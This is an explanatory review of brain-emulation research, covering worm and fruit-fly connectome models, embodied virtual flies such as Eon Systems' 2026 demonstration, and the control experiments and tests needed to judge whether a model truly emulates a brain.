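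Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton measured how signals travel through the worm in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They added one set of proteins to the worm's neurons that let them activate a neuron with light, and another that glowed when calcium in a neuron rose, which is a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and watched the others in the head. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible total. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

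The wiring predicted some of this. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but many directly connected pairs showed no response. Because a signal can reach a neuron by many routes, the team also simulated the whole network, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs that responded strongly in the simulation tended to respond more strongly in the worm. Across all pairs, however, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (R² was below zero).

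Randi and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they used a computer to find the best sign and strength for every wired connection, the fit improved but stayed poor. Neuropeptides can drift through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no synapse with the sender, so the team also tested mutant worms that cannot release them normally. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better, though still badly. In normal worms, activating the neuron RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses, produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would stay silent. Those responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

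Signals outside synapses probably explain only part of the mismatch. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, about 4% of those that responded, though its strict test would have missed others. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. The worms were held still during the experiment, and their added genes made them so unhealthy that they crawled at less than a fifth of normal speed. Peptides may matter less in a human brain, because they spread by diffusion, which works best over short distances like those inside a millimetre-long worm.

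The measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did. Modellers have also begun to test models against these responses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) reports stimulating a model's neurons one at a time and comparing the results with the Princeton atlas.

The most detailed worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group in Beijing published in December 2024. It divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long and includes 14 types of ion channel. The group checked five model neurons against electrode recordings and gave the others similar properties according to their function. A computer then adjusted the connections until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those in calcium recordings. The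 network drives a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the food concentration around the body feeds back into its sensory neurons. The model zigzags towards food, as real worms do, and removing its synapses or gap junctions impairs its forward movement.

*Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, an announcement from Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center, says that BAAIWorm simulates all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 simulated neurons and list the full nervous system as future work. They also report that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides. BAAIWorm doesn't strictly require each synapse to match the chemical its neuron releases, so a synapse could have the wrong sign even though the model matches the recordings. Crawling is not a demanding test either, because Kim and Shlizerman (2018), in *Dynamic Worm*, had already built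 a different model that could crawl forward and backward and turn.

It is also unclear which worm these models represent. 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A model that combines one worm's wiring with other worms' recordings may not match any individual.

### A fly brain with one free parameter

Given the worm's history, the first model of a whole adult fly brain worked surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used 127,400 neurons from the female fly connectome. They treated every neuron as the same kind of point neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire because it gradually loses the charge that its inputs produce. Two equations describe neuron i between spikes:

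dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage and g_i is the input currently acting on it. V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). The voltage drifts back to rest over about T = 20 milliseconds, and the input fades over about τ = 5 milliseconds. When another neuron j spikes, g_i changes after a short delay by

w_ji = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × W

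The sign is +1 if neuron j excites and −1 if it inhibits. When v_i reaches −45 mV, neuron i spikes, returns to rest and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

The synapse counts came from the connectome, the signs from software that predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and nearly all the other values from earlier studies of flies. The only free parameter was W, the effect of a single synapse. Shiu and colleagues set it to 0.275 mV so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. With these values, one spike at one synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at almost the same time to make the neuron spike.

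The team had tuned W to make sugar activate MN9, so that response was not a prediction, but it did depend on the real wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations. They then made new predictions and tested them in living flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off.

| Prediction | Test in living flies | Result |
|---|---|---|
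| Activating any of 11 cell types, out of 106, will extend the proboscis | Activate each type with light | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Taste neurons called Ir94e will suppress feeding, but not if the sugar is strong | Activate them while offering weak or strong sugar | Correct in both cases |
| Six neuron types are needed for a fly to extend its proboscis to water | Silence each type with light | 5 of the 6 reduced the response |
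| Sugar-sensing neurons help a fly respond to water | Silence them and offer water | Fewer flies responded |
| One group of touch neurons in the antenna will strongly activate a grooming neuron, and another group will not | Activate each group and record from the grooming neuron | Correct |

The Ir94e result is especially good evidence because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to food. The antenna result is a good test of the whole network because the direct connections alone would not predict it. Both groups of touch neurons connect directly to the grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses, but in the model three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal. The team has not yet confirmed this inhibition in flies.

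Overall, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. That figure is somewhat inflated, because most of the 106 cell types in the proboscis test had no effect. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, while the model was right for 101, or 95%. Without that test, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84%.

The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting them has no effect. The model therefore missed a neuron called Phantom, which probably extends the proboscis by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed to predict how much a neuron called Usnea matters for feeding. Blocking a gene that neurons need to make peptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so Usnea probably works partly through peptides, which the model leaves out. The results also depended on the assumption that glutamate always inhibits. When the team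 assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of false alarms in the proboscis test rose from 1% to 16%.

Feeding and grooming are also favourable cases because both are quick, mostly inborn responses with known sensory neurons at one end and known motor or command neurons at the other. The team does not expect the model's absolute spike rates to be accurate, and it warns that the model will probably perform badly on circuits with constant background inhibition or a lot of neuromodulation.

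### Fitting a circuit to its job

Giving every neuron the same properties works poorly when timing matters, as it does for detecting motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) describes a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. In this model the properties can differ between neurons, and the team found them by training the network to detect motion as the real circuit does.

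A fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so the team assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike. Each type had its own resting voltage and response time, and each connection between two types had its own strength per synapse. This left 734 numbers to find instead of more than a million. The team showed the network clips from an animated film. They used deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, to adjust the numbers until a second, smaller network could estimate the motion in the clips from the neurons' activity. They trained the model without any recordings from flies.

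The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the ten models correctly predicted whether each of the 32 cell types with a known response responds more strongly to light or dark. They also identified T4 and T5, the fly's first motion-detecting neurons, and matched much of what is known about how those neurons work. Networks with the right wiring but random values predicted the responses to light and dark well but motion detection poorly. Networks trained on the task without the detailed wiring also did badly.

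But the 50 networks did not all arrive at the same solution. Real T4c neurons, a subtype of T4, respond to upward motion. In some networks the simulated ones responded to downward motion, and in others to no particular direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the correct group and 5.316 for the reversed one, a difference of less than half a percent. In the reversed networks, two types of neuron that feed into T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recording from T4c in a fly is therefore enough to rule out the wrong networks and correct the predictions for the two input types.

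Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works best when each neuron connects to only a few others, because the network then has fewer ways to perform its task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. Models built only from data on which neurons connect predicted the activity of single neurons with a correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. With estimates of connection strength as well, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case.

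This is encouraging for larger brains, where most pairs of neurons have no connection. However, the method needs a known task, and for most circuits in the human cortex, nobody can state the task precisely enough to train a network on it. The method also needs a good list of cell types. When the team merged the excitatory types into one type and the inhibitory types into another, the model did no better than one with random values.

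### Why matching activity is not enough

Suppose that builders could record every neuron in a brain and adjust their model until it produced the same activity. The model could still have the wrong parameters, because different combinations can have the same effect. The simplest example is the steady voltage of a single neuron, which is an average of the voltages that its channels pull towards, weighted by how open the channels are:

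V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂) / (g₁ + g₂)

Suppose the first set of channels pulls the voltage towards −70 mV and the second, opened by excitatory synapses, pulls it towards 0 mV. A neuron with g₁ = 10 and g₂ = 1 settles at −63.6 mV, and so does one with g₁ = 20 and g₂ = 2, so recording that voltage can't distinguish them. But adding 1 to g₂ in each neuron moves the first to −58.3 mV and the second only to −60.9 mV.

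Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed the same problem for a whole circuit in 2004. They studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and ion channels. About 450,000 of them, or 2%, produced a realistic rhythm, although their parameters varied widely. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a more recent set of model circuits in which the neurons all fired in the same order with similar timing, even though 7 of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the modellers allowed.

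Living animals vary in the same way. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that the strengths of synapses and ion channels can differ several-fold between circuits with nearly identical activity. These differences become visible under stress, such as extreme temperatures, when the rhythm fails differently in different crabs.

This variability helps emulation in one respect, because it means a circuit can work without exact values. But a model with the wrong combination may behave normally until it is used in a situation its builders never tested. Ion channels could be a particular problem, because a connectome contains only the synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that changes to ion channels disrupted the crab rhythm more than changes to synapses did. That result comes from a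 model of one small circuit that generates its own rhythm, so it may not apply to the cortex.

Better statistics can at least show what is still uncertain. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method that searches for every parameter combination consistent with the data, and applies it to 31 parameters of the crab circuit. To choose between the combinations, researchers usually have to interfere with the neurons. If two neurons are active together, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or a third may drive both. Activating one and watching the other can help distinguish these possibilities.

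In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Nobody could do the same in a person, because the light-sensitive proteins require genetic changes to living neurons and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to larger brains. This would work only if that relationship is similar enough across species, which nobody has yet shown.

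### Fast activity and slow change

The fly models described so far reproduce activity that lasts from milliseconds to seconds, and their synapses don't change while they run. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted synapse strengths during training, but they did so to find missing values, not to model how a fly learns.

A human brain model with fixed synapses might recognise a friend, answer questions and recall childhood events, because the connections behind those abilities would already be in the scan. But it would not remember a conversation once the neural activity from it faded, and it could not learn a new job or get used to an unfamiliar simulated body. Some people with damage to the hippocampus also cannot form new memories of events, but unlike this model, they can still learn new physical skills.

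To let a model learn, its builders need rules for how synapses change. One well-studied rule depends on the order of spikes. If the sending neuron spikes shortly before the receiving one, the synapse grows stronger, and if it spikes shortly afterwards, the synapse grows weaker:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender spikes first

Δw = −A₋ e^(−Δt/τ₋) if the receiver spikes first

Δt is the time between the two spikes, A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes in synaptic strength, and τ₊ and τ₋ determine how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows, typically over tens of milliseconds. A scan may give a good estimate of a synapse's present strength, w, but the A and τ values determine how it would have changed if the brain had gone on living. These values differ between types of synapse, and neuromodulators such as dopamine can change them or reverse the effect. Other rules cover the growth of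 new synapses, the loss of old ones and changes in ion channels.

Small mistakes in these rules would accumulate. If an error strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1% each day, the synapse would reach 2.7 times its correct strength after 1,000 days. Real brains have ways of keeping their activity within limits, and a model would need those too. An emulation could therefore pass every test in its first hour and still drift from normal behaviour over a year. The worm would be an easy place to look for this problem, since it can learn to avoid a smell it associates with harm, but no worm emulation can yet do so.

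A model that never learned anything new would still need the original brain's memories, and a scan can supply them only if they are stored in lasting structures. There is good evidence that they are. Long-term memories survive both near-drowning in cold water and operations in which surgeons cool the brain until its electrical activity stops. Since 2012, experimenters have made mice recall particular memories by activating selected neurons, and have erased others by weakening particular synapses. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but conclusive evidence was still lacking. Other candidates include ion channels, the insulation around axons and the protein nets that surround some neurons. If any of these stores much of the information,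 an accurate map of synapses would not be enough to recover the memories.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists about this and received 312 replies (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). Of the respondents, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The researchers asked them to imagine a brain preserved perfectly by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain chemically and then stores it in a glassy state.

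| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, and not of molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone, in theory, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, molecules included? | 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a preserved brain holds enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median 41% |
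| How likely is it that someone could, in theory, build an emulation with the original's long-term memories from a preserved brain, using recordings only from other animals of the species? | Median 40% |
| How likely is it if recordings from the same animal's brain cells are also available? | Median 62% |

Respondents disagreed more sharply than the medians suggest. On decoding memories, their answers clustered around two values, about 10% and about 75%. Memory specialists gave a median of 30% and the conference group 50%, though the difference could be due to chance. The increase from 40% to 62% suggests that many respondents think recordings could supply something about an individual that structure leaves out. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to emulate a stored brain, because nobody can record its activity after death.

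These numbers are also rough. An emulation with all of an animal's long-term memories would need far more information than decoding a few of them, yet the two medians are almost the same. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, although the survey paid $75 and $20 respectively. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so emulation enthusiasts are less likely to have been especially keen to answer.

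The people who ran the survey have a stake in the subject. In the preprint, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that Emil Kendziorra heads a company that preserves people after death and that Andrew McKenzie works for a non-profit that preserves brains. CryoDAO, an association that funds preservation research, paid for the study, and Kendziorra sits on its board. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book that argues for abolishing death. These interests don't make the answers false, and the team published the questions and data. But the survey asked people to assume perfect preservation, which probably makes the results look better for the field than a question about ordinary practice would.

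### Models that learn from recordings alone

Some researchers avoid needing the missing parameters by recording many neurons and training an artificial neural network to predict their activity, instead of copying the wiring. They call the result a "digital twin". In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published one for the mouse visual cortex, trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching film clips. With a little extra data, it could predict the responses of neurons in new mice. It could also predict responses to images unlike those in the films, such as moving dots and noise patterns.

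The digital twin is a simulation in this field's terms. It has an output for each recorded neuron, but the calculations behind that output do not follow the brain's connections. It predicts how the visual cortex will respond to a new film, which is valuable for vision research. It could not reliably predict the effect of removing an unrecorded neuron, and it contains the mouse's memories only so far as they affected the recorded responses.

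Learning from recordings also takes a lot of data, even for a worm. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A human model would be harder still, because recordings of single human neurons come only from patients and cover very small parts of the brain. Whole-brain scanners cannot pick out single neurons, so a model trained on their data could not reproduce what each neuron does.

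Recordings and wiring may be most useful together. The MICrONS Consortium collected both for the same neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and the 2025 twin could predict some of those neurons' cell types and connections from their activity alone. Emulating a preserved brain requires the opposite, predicting activity from structure. Researchers could use data like these to test how well they can do that in a mammal.

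## Giving the model a body and testing whether it is an emulation

A brain model without a body can show which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, but it cannot walk, feed or escape. To test its behaviour, researchers have to give it a body and surroundings. A brain also needs a body to work normally, because much of what it senses results from its own actions. When a fly turns, the scene moves across its eyes, and each step changes the load on its legs.

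A body makes the model's behaviour visible, but simulated bodies often come with software that can already make them walk. A video of a walking fly therefore doesn't show whether the brain model contributed to the steps.

### Closing the loop

Researchers connect a brain model to a body by repeating four steps:

1. Software converts events in the simulated world into activity in sensory neurons. If a leg touches sugar, for example, the taste neurons on that leg fire.
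2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads over the next few milliseconds.
3. Software reads certain output neurons and converts their activity into forces at the joints.
4. A physics program works out how the body moves, which changes what the senses detect.

In a real fly, the third step uses a lot of neural circuitry. Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, whose circuits coordinate the muscles. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a nervous system made up largely of such distributed, local circuits. A model of the brain alone has no nerve cord, so its builders must supply a substitute.

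Two simulated fly bodies are widely used, NeuroMechFly and flybody. NeuroMechFly has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. According to *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of brain-body models, flybody's makers used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to make the body walk and fly as real flies had done in recordings. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The network contains no fly wiring, so a virtual fly can walk realistically without any model of a fly's brain.

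### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross announced that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", quoted in ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix* (2026). Michael Andregg, the chief executive, seemed to confirm on X that Eon had "uploaded" a fruit fly.

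The announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, also said the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the score of Shiu and colleagues' model on the proboscis test. The score was inflated because most of the cell types had no effect, and it doesn't measure how well the model can control a body.

A few days later, Eon Systems explained its methods in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined models that other researchers had already published. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' point-neuron model, and the body was NeuroMechFly. Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion vision supplied activity for the visual neurons, but Eon called it somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behavior.

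The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. They do so about six times during one cycle of a walking fly's leg, but a flying fly beats its wings three times between exchanges. Eon acknowledged that the interval may be too long for some behaviours.

Eon used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons as controls. Their activity goes to walking controllers that came with NeuroMechFly, which Eon modified slightly. Eon says these controllers learned to walk by imitating real flies. It compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

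| Behaviour in the video | What the connectome model contributed | What other components contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in the neuron type oDN1 set the forward speed | The controllers coordinated all six legs |
| Turning towards food | Taste signals reached the steering neurons DNa01 and DNa02 | Hand-chosen rules set how sharply the fly turned, and the controllers moved the legs |
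| Grooming | Touch neurons in the antennae activated descending neurons for grooming | Software turned virtual dust into touch signals, and a controller moved the front legs |
| Feeding | Taste neurons activated MN9, which helps extend the proboscis | The body model carried out the movement |
| Seeing | Very little | The separate visual model produced the activity |

The connectome therefore helped select what the fly did and when, but it did not compute the leg movements. For feeding and grooming, this selection is a real result, though Shiu and colleagues had already shown it without a body. The video added evidence that the parts can run together.

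Eon acknowledges many limits. The fly has few senses and behaviours, and its neurons are highly simplified. Hunger, hormones, learning and other changes of internal state are mostly missing. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The company also warned against treating the result as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, later told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" is the better term, because neuroscientists also use "digital twin" for models trained on an animal's recorded activity.

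Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it argues that a body with its own walking software can turn even badly timed signals into plausible steps. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. This is probably true of walking but less likely to be true of feeding, because sugar almost never activated MN9 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connections in their model. Eon could have checked which behaviours depend on the fly's wiring by running its simulation with shuffled connections, but it reported no such test.

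### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington released a deliberately wrong model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the roundworm's 302 neurons to the flybody model. They randomly mixed the readings from 148 sensors in the fly's body and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network then read the worm's motor neurons and controlled the fly's legs through 42 actuators.

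The team trained only this last network, using reinforcement learning to make it imitate real flies, and kept the worm's wiring fixed. The resulting creature walked with realistic joint movements and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone use more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total.

The experiment shows that a connectome model can drive realistic behaviour without containing any of the circuits that normally produce it, so realistic walking is no evidence that a model has the right connectome. To get such evidence, builders have to repeat the experiment with a wrong or random connectome and show that the behaviour gets worse. If they trained any part of the original model, they should retrain that part for each substitute connectome. Otherwise, the substitute may fail only because that part was trained to work with the original.

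*eLife* published the paper with three reviews in August 2026. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the main claim solid but asked for more analysis and a fuller description of the methods. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would do equally well in place of the worm, but they didn't test this, which is the paper's most important omission. One reviewer asked them to run that control with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system.

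Another reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits might have contributed something useful, because worms also move rhythmically. The paper attributes the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals from the stepping legs, which makes a useful contribution less likely but doesn't rule it out. The third reviewer doubted that the lesson applies equally to behaviour without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight, and asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start.

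Jin, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University had already run some of the missing controls on a different model. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), they built a controller from the fly's connectome and trained it to move flybody. They gave three other networks the same training. The first had the fly's wiring with its connections swapped around, but each neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs. The second had random wiring, and the third was an ordinary artificial network with more adjustable values than the connectome model.

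| Network | Average direction error, walking straight | Average direction error, turning sharply |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Swapped connections | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 7.2° | 13.9° |
| Random wiring | 11.3° | 125.4° |

The real wiring gave the best results, so it probably contains something useful for controlling a fly's body. But the network with swapped connections and the ordinary network also learned to walk. Jin and colleagues also treated the chemical glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that made Shiu and colleagues' untrained model less accurate. Jin and colleagues' controller may therefore have many synapses with the wrong sign, but training seems to have compensated for them.

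### Running the wiring without training

One way to keep training from hiding errors is to leave the model untrained. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 cells, and kept the values from Shiu and colleagues' model. In NeuroMechFly, their simulated fly found 95% of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas. With the connections shuffled, it found 18%. When the team switched off its senses and replayed the leg commands from the successful runs, starting from a slightly different direction, it found 2%.

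This looks like strong evidence that the wiring can navigate, but the connection between brain and body included a hand-written rule. The software compared the odour on the fly's left and right and slowed the legs on the stronger side, which turned the fly towards the source. The brain model supplied one number, v, for how attractive the odour was. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system from its description and gives the rule as multiplying the speed of those legs by

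1 − 0.8|e|v

where e is the difference in odour between the two sides. If e is 0.5, the intact network's value of v = 1.50 slows the legs by 60%. With shuffled wiring, v falls to 0.15 and the legs slow by only 6%, so the fly barely turns.

Muñoz Arias then set v to 1 for every network, whatever its neurons were doing. The lesioned networks in the table lacked most or all of the mushroom body, the region where flies learn about odours.

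| Odour sources found, out of 32 | Intact wiring | Shuffled wiring | Mushroom body lesioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 30.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Rebuilt version | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt version with v fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With v fixed, the wrong wiring worked as well as the right wiring. When Muñoz Arias switched off the odour rule instead, the intact fly found 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk, so the rule was steering the fly, while the wiring classified the odour as attractive. The rebuilt fly did noticeably worse than the original, so it is not an exact copy, but the original experiment supports the same conclusion. Minnick and colleagues restored navigation in a lesioned fly by fixing v at a high value, and they state that their tests do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

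Muñoz Arias also ran maps of a female and a male fly with simulated muscles and motors. In both, sugar made the fly extend its proboscis in all five runs, and the leg circuits resisted pushes on a joint. In the male, an expanding dark shape on one side strongly activated the escape neurons on that side. Neither map could hold the body upright or coordinate the six legs. In free flight without a trained controller, the fly tipped more than 45 degrees within a quarter of a second.

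The missing coordination may depend on things that a connectome leaves out, such as gap junctions and neuromodulators. Inaccuracies in the simulated body may also explain it. The flight model's rotation died down about four times faster than a real fly's, which changes what the nervous system has to do to keep the fly stable. An embodied model's failure therefore doesn't show that its brain model is wrong.

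### The minimum for calling a model an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web version of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives five criteria for a minimal brain emulation. It defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons, whereas the full report uses 90%.

| Criterion | Eon's fly | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes roughly all the brain's neurons | Eon gives about 140,000; the published brain model had 127,400, or 91% | Yes at 90%, uncertain at 95% |
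| Follows an accurate map of the synapses | Uses the connectome of a real fly, with predicted signs and no gap junctions | Yes, for chemical synapses |
| Represents different types of cell | Neurons in the brain model differ in wiring and sign but otherwise behave alike | Barely |
| Uses point neurons or something more detailed | Uses point neurons | Yes |
| Works at the timescale of spikes | The brain model does, though it exchanges signals with the body only every 15 milliseconds | Yes, within the brain |

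On a generous reading, the Eon fly contains a minimal emulation of a fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues' model would have earned the same score in 2024, before it had a body, because the criteria don't require a body, plasticity or neuromodulators. They cover what a model must include, not how accurate it must be. On the report's wider scales, the Eon fly would get the lowest score for plasticity and close to the lowest for neuromodulation.

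Shiu, one of the report's five authors, owns shares in Eon, as the web version discloses. The report came out months before the video, so its criteria were not a response to the video. Still, a company could truthfully say that its model meets a published definition of emulation even if the model cannot learn, get hungry or take a step without borrowed software.

### How to judge the next claim

Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard tests among the field's main problems, and *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* recommends a minimum set. The experiments on virtual flies suggest that such a set should require builders to publish their code, list every component outside the brain model, and write down which results would count as failure, all before testing begins.

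Testers can start by checking whether the model predicts recordings of neural activity that the builders did not use. It should do better than a simple guess, such as each neuron's average activity. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the model's activity should also match the animal's when the animal is doing nothing in particular. Passing does not prove that the model is an emulation, because a network trained on recordings can predict activity without having the brain's wiring. The recordings are also incomplete. The best cover about half of a roundworm's neurons and 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

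Switching neurons on or off in both the animal and the model is a better test of causes. Minnick and colleagues tried this on 15 pathways whose effects in flies were already known. Seven behaved as expected and stopped working when the team shuffled the wiring. In one partial failure, the escape signal reached the giant fibre, the descending neuron that triggers take-off, but did not pass to the jump muscle's motor neuron. In real flies, gap junctions carry that signal, and the model worked once the team added a connection in their place.

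Removing neurons can damage a model whichever ones are removed, so testers need to compare the result with removing the same number at random. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the fly reached none of three odour sources, but when they removed equally many neurons at random, it reached 2.55 on average. These tests can still miss errors in neurons that nobody switches on or off, and in slow chemical signals that a brief experiment doesn't trigger.

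The wrong-connectome control should use several kinds of shuffling, since each destroys different information. In Muñoz Arias's models, the feeding neuron MN9 stopped firing when shuffling moved connections anywhere in the nervous system, but kept firing when it moved them only between neurons of the same type. Feeding therefore depends on which types of neuron connect, not which individual neurons.

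The number of shuffled networks matters too. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still score above or below all n shuffled networks with probability 2/(n + 1). With five shuffled networks, as in most of Muñoz Arias's tests, that probability is one in three. Reducing it to 5% takes 39 shuffled networks. Even then, the control tests only the part of the brain's activity that reaches the body. In the odour experiment that was a single number, so almost any network that produced the right number would have passed.

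Next, testers should put the model in situations that neither it nor its controllers met during training. They could tilt the floor, remove a leg, or offer food while the fly is covered in dust. Carboncopies Foundation points out that Eon's arena may have been so simple that only one action made sense at any moment. Testers should also try the same changes on the walking software without the brain model, because the software may handle a slope by itself. Coping well doesn't prove emulation, since AI built from scratch can also handle new situations. Making the same mistakes as the animal would be stronger evidence.

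Learning needs its own test, with a control to check that the model has learned the right association. Minnick and colleagues let certain synapses in the model's mushroom body weaken when a punishment signal arrived together with an odour. Before training, all 20 flies went to the odour, and afterwards none did. But flies that received the punishment signal alone avoided the odour just as much, so the model had not learned to connect the two. Its odour neurons were active all the time, even when there was no odour. After the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15%, only the flies that had received the signal and the odour together avoided the odour. A test that checked only whether trained flies avoided the odour would have passed the faulty version. Short experiments would also miss slow changes that make a model drift away from normal behaviour over weeks.

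The hardest test is whether the model resembles the animal it came from more than it resembles others of the same species. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) compared maps of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, using maps from four flies and alternative versions of some of them. Changing only the software that detects synapses altered one fly's map by 56% to 115% of the difference between the two most similar flies, depending on the measure. An apparent difference between individuals could therefore come from the mapping process.

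Yad and Nabila also trained models to remember a direction using each fly's wiring. The typical error was less than 2 degrees on the wiring a model had trained with, but 82 to 92 degrees on another fly's, where guessing gives 90. The models failed on other flies' wiring because they were fragile, so the failure isn't evidence that each model had captured an individual. Changing all their connection strengths by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees, and models also failed on a different version of their own fly's map.

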